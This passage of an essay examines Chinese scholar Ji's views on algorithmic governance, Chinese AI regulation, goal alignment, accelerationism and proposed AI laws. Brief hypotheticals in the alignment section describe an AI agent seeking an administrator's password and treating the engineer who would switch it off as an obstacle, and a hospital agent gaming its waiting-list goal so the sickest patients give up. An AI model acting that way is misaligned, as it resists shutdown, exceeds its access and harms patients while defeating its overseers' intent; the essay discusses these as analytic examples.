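| What limits surveillance? | Consent or another legal ground, and no excessive collection (arts. 6, 13) | Statutory powers and necessity (art. 34) |
| Must they tell people about it? | Yes, with exceptions for secrecy and emergencies (arts. 17–18) | Yes, with the same exceptions and another where notice would obstruct their duties (art. 35) |
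| Who punishes violations? | Regulators, with fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover (art. 66) | Superiors or regulators, who order corrections and discipline officials (art. 68) |

The filing duty comes from the *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions*, which four government departments issued and which took effect in March 2022. They cover internet information services, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, classifies them as applying mainly to the private sector.

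Under these provisions, users can turn off personalized recommendations and delete the labels that a platform attaches to them, according to a Chinese commentary that CSIS, an American think tank, published in translation. Companies must protect the pay and rest of workers whom algorithms dispatch, such as delivery riders, and may not use people's habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. The drafters dropped a ban on discriminatory labels, a rule the commentary described as too vague to apply.

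Filing is a weak form of justification. A provider has ten working days after launching a service to register its algorithm, so the public may be using it before it is registered. Liu Tianlong (2025), in *算法推荐服务提供者备案义务的困境检视与制度完善* ("Problems and Reform of the Algorithm Filing Duty"), adds that lawyers dispute the legal status of filing, that its required contents are unclear and that the public learns too little from it. Under the penalty clause that Digital Policy Alert reproduces, fines run from 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, a trivial sum for a large platform. Regulators can also apply pressure through campaigns, such as one from November 2024 to February 2025 that targeted manipulated rankings, unfair treatment of workers and discriminatory pricing on platforms.

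Later rules extended the same approach. The interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, govern services offered to the public in mainland China. 王 and 杨 explain in *AI合规实务文章系列(一)* ("Practical Articles on AI Compliance") that providers must file their algorithms if the service can shape opinion or mobilize people. Since September 2025, labelling rules have required visible marks on AI-generated content and hidden ones in its metadata. This is in line with Ji's earlier call for digital watermarks to make such content trustworthy and clarify responsibility for it. But a label only shows that a machine produced a text, which does not help someone challenge a decision about her. An AI clause in the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, provides for state support for AI and closer monitoring of its risks, but it adds no procedure for individuals either.

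Chinese law therefore does bind the state, even though the AI rules focus on companies. But outsiders check companies more often than the state. A regulator can fine a company, while the checks on a government agency come mostly from other parts of the government. Courts could narrow this gap by hearing suits against agencies over wrong codes and ordering quick relief.

### Whether procedure can hold

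*Rule by Algorithm* (2025), by Michelle Miao, a legal scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, gives a reason to doubt that they will. Miao studied health codes and China's social credit schemes, which reward people and businesses with good records and restrict those with poor ones. She argues that algorithms offer authoritarian rulers three advantages over law. They tighten control over officials who might bend a rule, let the state watch and steer individuals in real time, and make political choices look like neutral technology. A health code that changes colour on a screen looks like data, so people are less likely to recognize it as a political act and challenge it than they would a law that restricts travel.

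In Miao's account, the law remains in place but matters less where code can do the same job without legal procedures that get in the way, such as hearings and appeals. This is a serious problem for Ji, whose remedy would restore those procedures. A government that chose code partly to avoid them will not accept them just because they are better designed.

Her first advantage looks weaker after Henan, where officials used the system as they liked. The sociologist Chuncheng Liu, drawing on interviews and media reports, likewise found that errors, breakdowns and exclusions repeatedly disrupted the health code, and that keeping it running took a great deal of hidden human work. This slightly helps Ji's case, because procedure can constrain people more easily than it can constrain code. People decided what would turn a code red, and anyone with the password could change it. A rule requiring agencies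 to record each manual change and show the record to the person affected would have exposed the Zhengzhou officials without a scandal. But a court or regulator would still have to be willing to enforce it against the city.

Ji ends his article by saying that it remains to be seen how the digital rule of law would restrain the Algorithmic Leviathan, and whether it can give cyberspace a new foundation of legitimacy.

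## AI risk, alignment and the dispute over a Chinese AI law

Ji's remedies for the Algorithmic Leviathan assume that somebody controls the code and can answer for it. He fears that large language models may undermine that assumption.

### How a model might escape control

In his article on sovereignty, Ji begins with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that people know more than they can say. Nobody can write down all the rules that a fluent speaker follows, so programmers can't turn them into instructions. Neural networks don't need such instructions, because training adjusts their internal weights to reduce their errors on the training data. These networks improved suddenly when developers made them much larger. Ji concludes that the AI starts to shape itself, and that it could then develop values very different from ours and escape human control.

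The last step leaves out a condition, because loss of control requires a system that acts over many steps and chooses its own means. Learned features make a system hard to inspect, but a spam filter learns for itself which features of an email matter and has no goals. If a company tells an AI agent to keep its website running whatever happens, the agent might work out that it needs an administrator's password, or that the engineer who plans to switch it off is an obstacle, although nobody gave it either idea.

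Ji came closer to this argument in a keynote at Tech Week Shanghai in 2026. The main account of the keynote is a United Nations University report, *Why AI Governance is a Marathon* (2026), rather than Ji's own text. The report emphasizes agents that plan several steps ahead and work across platforms with little supervision, and cites Stanford's AI Index for a rise of more than 55 per cent in AI safety incidents in 2025. That figure is weak evidence of loss of control, since incidents also rise when more people use AI.

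### Goal alignment instead of value alignment

Many researchers hope to keep AI safe through value alignment, which means making a system act on human moral values. According to UNU, Ji prefers what he calls goal alignment. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Moral values, social norms and political traditions differ across civilizations.
2. A single ethic imposed on advanced AI everywhere would be conceptually fragile and politically contentious.
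3. States can still agree that AI systems should be predictable, auditable, controllable and safe.
4. They should therefore build common rules around those properties, without first settling their moral differences.

Ji divides the work among three groups. Governments set enforceable minimum standards, such as safety thresholds for moving data across borders, and build test environments with companies. Companies use international technical standards to help build the requirements into their products and internal audits. International organizations harmonize those standards and help countries recognize each other's certificates.

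The proposal has some appeal because two governments that disagree about free speech may both want a model to stop when its operator tells it to. Engineers can also test whether it does.

But moral disagreement may not be the main obstacle. In *分布式AI治理* ("Distributed AI Governance"), the economist Jiang Xiaojuan (2025) cites a count of at least 200 sets of AI ethics principles issued between 2016 and mid-2022. They largely agree on fairness, transparency, privacy and human control, yet states have done little to enforce them. Agreement on the word "fairness" may hide real differences, so this does not refute Ji's first premise. But by Jiang's account, human control has not been enforced much more than the other principles.

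### Controllable by whom, and for what?

Suppose a city buys a system that reads private messages and reports anyone who criticizes the mayor. The system is predictable because it flags the same kinds of messages every time, auditable because it keeps a complete log, and controllable because it carries out every order from the mayor's office. It is also in no danger of escaping. Such a system is a small Algorithmic Leviathan, but it passes all of Ji's tests unless "safe" also means safe for the critics.

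The critics would also want to audit the system. Ji's division of labour, as UNU reports it, gives tasks to governments, companies and international organizations, but none to courts or the people affected by AI decisions. This gap is surprising because Ji's theory depends on hearing both sides, though UNU may have left something out.

The purpose of control matters even when nobody abuses that control. Suppose a hospital tells an AI agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent makes the booking form so long that the sickest patients give up. The agent has followed its instructions and left a clear record. To say that it did something wrong, one has to make a value judgement that the hospital should care more about treating patients than about the length of the list.

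Ji seemed to accept this in 2025, when he wrote that procedures need a prior consensus on values. He could reconcile the two positions by keeping that consensus minimal. States might agree, for example, that anyone subject to an AI decision may see the reasons for it and reply to them. That would give the mayor's critics a role. But this is a moral commitment that some governments would reject, so goal alignment would no longer avoid all moral disagreement.

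Ji's objection to value alignment also covers only part of the subject. His point about civilizations applies to the political question of which values a model should have. Developers also face the technical question of whether a model actually pursues the aims they gave it, whatever those aims are. If models can develop values of their own, as Ji fears, developers have to solve this technical problem before anyone can rely on controlling the models.

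### The accelerationists

In June 2026 Ji published his essay on accelerationism, the family of views that technological change should be sped up even if it dissolves existing institutions. He begins by contrasting humanists such as Descartes and Polanyi, who hold that some human abilities can't be computed, with people who believe that machines could eventually do everything people do. Some in the second group want strict regulation of AI research, and others want to speed it up. Ji says plenty has been written about regulation and devotes the essay to the accelerationists.

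He traces the idea mainly to the British philosopher Nick Land. In the 1990s Land described technology and capitalism as driving each other in a spiral towards a singularity, in which modern states and their laws would collapse. Left-wing accelerationists answered in 2013 that capitalism was holding technology back and that technology should serve social change. Land had by then moved to the right, drawing on the blogger and software engineer Curtis Yarvin for his 2012 essay "The Dark Enlightenment", which became a programme for the neo-reactionary movement. In their "neo-cameralism", a chief executive runs the state like a company, and decisions follow market signals and algorithms instead of public opinion.

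Effective accelerationism appeared after the release of ChatGPT in 2022 and is much more optimistic. Its supporters apply the second law of thermodynamics to society and conclude that acceleration is physically inevitable. Ji treats the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" (2023), by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, as their basic text.

Land contrasts "voice", meaning protest and argument, with "exit", meaning the freedom to leave, and calls free exit the only universal human right. Ji's theory of procedure centres on voice, which helps explain why neo-cameralism alarms him. The freedom to leave is also of little use to people who can't afford to move.

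### How far the idea reaches into US policy

Ji documents some of the personal links, citing press reports that Yarvin was a main guest at a right-wing publisher's party in Washington in January 2025 and that J. D. Vance, now vice-president, had publicly praised Yarvin's ideas.

Ji himself infers that these contacts influenced policy. He sees neo-cameralism at work in the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk proposed. He also writes that three measures "more or less" reflect effective accelerationism: a House bill banning state AI laws for ten years, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 and its legislative framework of March 2026. But he quotes nobody involved in drafting them. Lobbying by AI companies, the wish for uniform national rules and competition with China could explain the same measures.

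Ji also reports that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, are commonly seen as important supporters of effective accelerationism, but their records are mixed. Jiang notes that in 2023 Altman backed a proposal for an international AI agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, and Musk signed an open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful models.

The House bill is weaker evidence than Ji suggests. The House passed it in May 2025, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban on state AI laws, and Congress enacted the bill without the ban. Ji does not mention this. The White House kept trying to block state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge them in court, and the framework of March 2026 set out what the White House wanted from Congress.

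Ji adds a counterexample in a footnote. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model remarkably good at finding flaws in software, and US agencies became worried and began to intervene. American policy in this period looks more like industry support with exceptions for obvious dangers than like Land's wish to push institutions until they break.

### The law China has not yet passed

China's State Council announced in 2023 that it would work on an AI law. Within months a team at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published its own draft, as DigiChina's *Forum* recounts. A senior official of the national legislature later told a Beijing audience that a comprehensive law was not immediately urgent, according to MLex's *China's legislature weighs AI regulation, cites need for research, gradual approach*.

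Official language has since become more urgent. In its 2026 work plan, published on 11 May, the State Council promised to speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI. The legislature was more cautious in its plan of the same day, asking departments to research and draft such laws and saying it would schedule a review as circumstances allowed. Legal Daily (2026) quotes both plans in *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* ("Putting Innovation and Development First").

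The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, promised on 31 July and again on 3 November to speed up work on AI legislation. China still had no national AI law when Caixin (2026) reported the second promise in *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* ("China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation").

Lawmakers have meanwhile dealt with AI in other ways. In August they reviewed a road safety law revision that includes a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026). People's Daily's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026) reports that on 6 November they ratified an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization.

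### Which risks are real

Some Chinese scholars think lawyers have exaggerated the problem. In *人工智能法学研究的反智化批判* ("A Critique of Anti-Intellectualism in AI Legal Scholarship"), Liu Yanhong (2019) complained that her colleagues were labelling ordinary machines as AI. Some treated theft from cash machines as an AI problem, although China had used cash machines since 1987. Others wondered whether dismantling Sophia, a talking robot that received Saudi citizenship in 2017, would amount to murder. Liu saw no point in criminal penalties for AI, because a machine feels no pain, and wanted lawyers to apply existing doctrine to the people who build and use machines.

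Ji published an article on the ideas, law and policy of AI development in the same issue of *东方法学* ("Oriental Law"). He and Liu agree about courts more than one might expect. Liu also warned that designers could build their own biases or a company's interests into a black box, and she thought nobody had properly explained why courts needed AI.

They disagree about superintelligence. Liu asks why a machine cleverer than humans would obey laws written by today's lawyers. That is a good objection to drafting a criminal code for machines, but not to regulating the companies that might build them. If such a machine would ignore our laws, it is better to regulate its developers before it exists. Liu also treated autonomous machines as a distant prospect. That view is no longer realistic, because AI agents now choose their own steps.

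In *中國人工智能立法* ("Chinese AI Legislation"), Sun Xiaoxia (2026) accepts that AI brings new risks but doesn't want lawmakers to start from a list of them. He splits the Chinese word for intelligence, 智能, into 能, the capacity to act, and 智, the judgement to understand, explain and correct those actions. For Sun, much of the danger comes from a mismatch between a system's capacity, its judgement and its task. For example, a highly autonomous model that can't explain what it does may do little harm in a video game but serious harm in a hospital.

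Sun would write this idea of fit into the AI law now being prepared. Courts and schools would put human judgement before efficiency. In medicine and driving, both capacity and judgement would have to meet fixed standards. Finance and public administration would put audits and procedural justice first, while media and industry could favour efficiency as long as they protected copyright, authenticity and workers.

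Ji could accept nearly all of this for courts and public administration, but he would probably object to how little weight Sun gives to loss of control. Sun accuses worried people of the conjunction fallacy because they imagine bias, unemployment, privacy leaks and superintelligence all arriving together. Sun is right that several risks are less likely to occur together than any one of them is to occur, but a regulator also has to prepare for a single disaster. If three independent risks each have a 10 per cent chance of occurring, the chance that all three occur is 0.1³, or 0.1 per cent, but the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27 per cent.

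### Whether to legislate now

Mei Xiaying (2025), in *人工智能立法的基本问题* ("The Fundamental Issues of Artificial Intelligence Law"), argues that the time is not yet fully ripe for a unified AI law, which would need new and coherent concepts. He thinks transparency, accountability and explainability will not be coherent until someone opens the black box of deep learning. For now, he would develop theories of learning algorithms and of the relation between humans and machines, on the principle that humans stay in charge.

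Mei's argument is also a problem for goal alignment, which relies on audits. Auditors who can't tell why a model acts as it does can still test it and read its logs, but they will learn less about how it would behave in untested situations.

Zhi Zhenfeng, of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, gives a more practical reason to wait. He told Legal Daily that China should keep making rules field by field and pass a unified law once it understands the technology and its uses well enough. *Artificial Intelligence "Law(s)" in China* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes this approach for self-driving cars and financial AI, where local experiments become national standards.

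Zhang Linghan and Zhou Hui favor legislating now, and each has helped draft a law. Zhang worked on a scholars' draft from seven universities, and Zhou worked on the second version of the Academy's model law. Zhang and Zhou (2024) explain both drafts in a symposium, *人工智能法：必要性与可行性* ("An AI Law: Necessity and Feasibility").

| | Zhang's scholars' draft | Zhou's Model Law 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Strictest rules | "Key AI": critical infrastructure, systems that seriously affect life, liberty or dignity, and foundation models above a set level of capability | Activities on a "negative list", which need a permit in advance |
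| Lighter rules | Ordinary AI, with exemptions for research and free open-source AI | Filing for large services off the list, and no filing for small services or pure research |
| Protection for individuals | A chapter of rights, including rights to information, privacy and refusal | Duties of fairness and explainability for developers and providers |
| Help for industry | Shared computing power and data, and relief from some liability for those who comply | Tax credits for spending on safety, and easier use of copyrighted training data |

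Zhang's draft, with its chapter on rights, comes closer than Zhou's to Ji's concern that people should be able to contest decisions. Both drafters put more weight than Ji does on helping the industry. Zhang (2024) makes development the law's main aim in *中国需要一部怎样的《人工智能法》?* ("What Kind of AI Law Does China Need?"). In UNU's account, Ji recommends negative lists for data, which resemble the mechanism in Zhou's draft, but he does not discuss either draft.

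*法律如何实现动态治理* ("How Can Law Realize Dynamic Governance"), by Ji and Zhao Zerui (2025), directly addresses a general AI law and focuses more on the form it should take than on whether China should wait. Ji and Zhao compare three foreign models: government regulation of risk in the EU, industry self-regulation in the United States, and soft guidance through cooperation between government and business in Japan. They argue that all three use law to carry out a static idea of governance and overestimate how well governments or markets can handle uncertainty. In their view, a Chinese law should instead enable many parties to govern together through communication.

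This is recognizably Ji's theory of legal argumentation applied to regulation. It does not settle who takes part or who decides when participants disagree. Dai Xin of Peking University, also interviewed by Legal Daily, partly answers this by arguing that the law should concentrate on a framework that establishes who decides which questions and by what procedure.

### Governing without waiting for a law

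Jiang expects less from any general law, because regulators know too little about particular uses of AI and legislate too slowly. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to come into force, and ChatGPT appeared in the meantime. She would encourage companies, users and technical bodies to form many small communities, each with its own rules.

Her best example is Yuanbao, an AI assistant from the Chinese company Tencent. In early 2025 its user agreement gave Tencent a permanent, irrevocable right to use whatever people uploaded. Users protested, and Tencent revised the terms three times between 1 and 5 March, without any comment from the government. Under the final terms, users kept the rights to their content, and Tencent could use it to improve the product only if they opted in.

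Jiang and Ji both want many parties to take part in governing AI and value technical standards. But the Yuanbao users could read the terms and easily switch to a competitor, while a defendant can't choose a court with different software. Ji's hearings and appeals offer the defendant protection that competition does not. Jiang would reserve public authority for serious harms and require companies to disclose their rules. She also wants outsiders to be able to question how algorithms review public content, which is close to Ji's demand for open argument.
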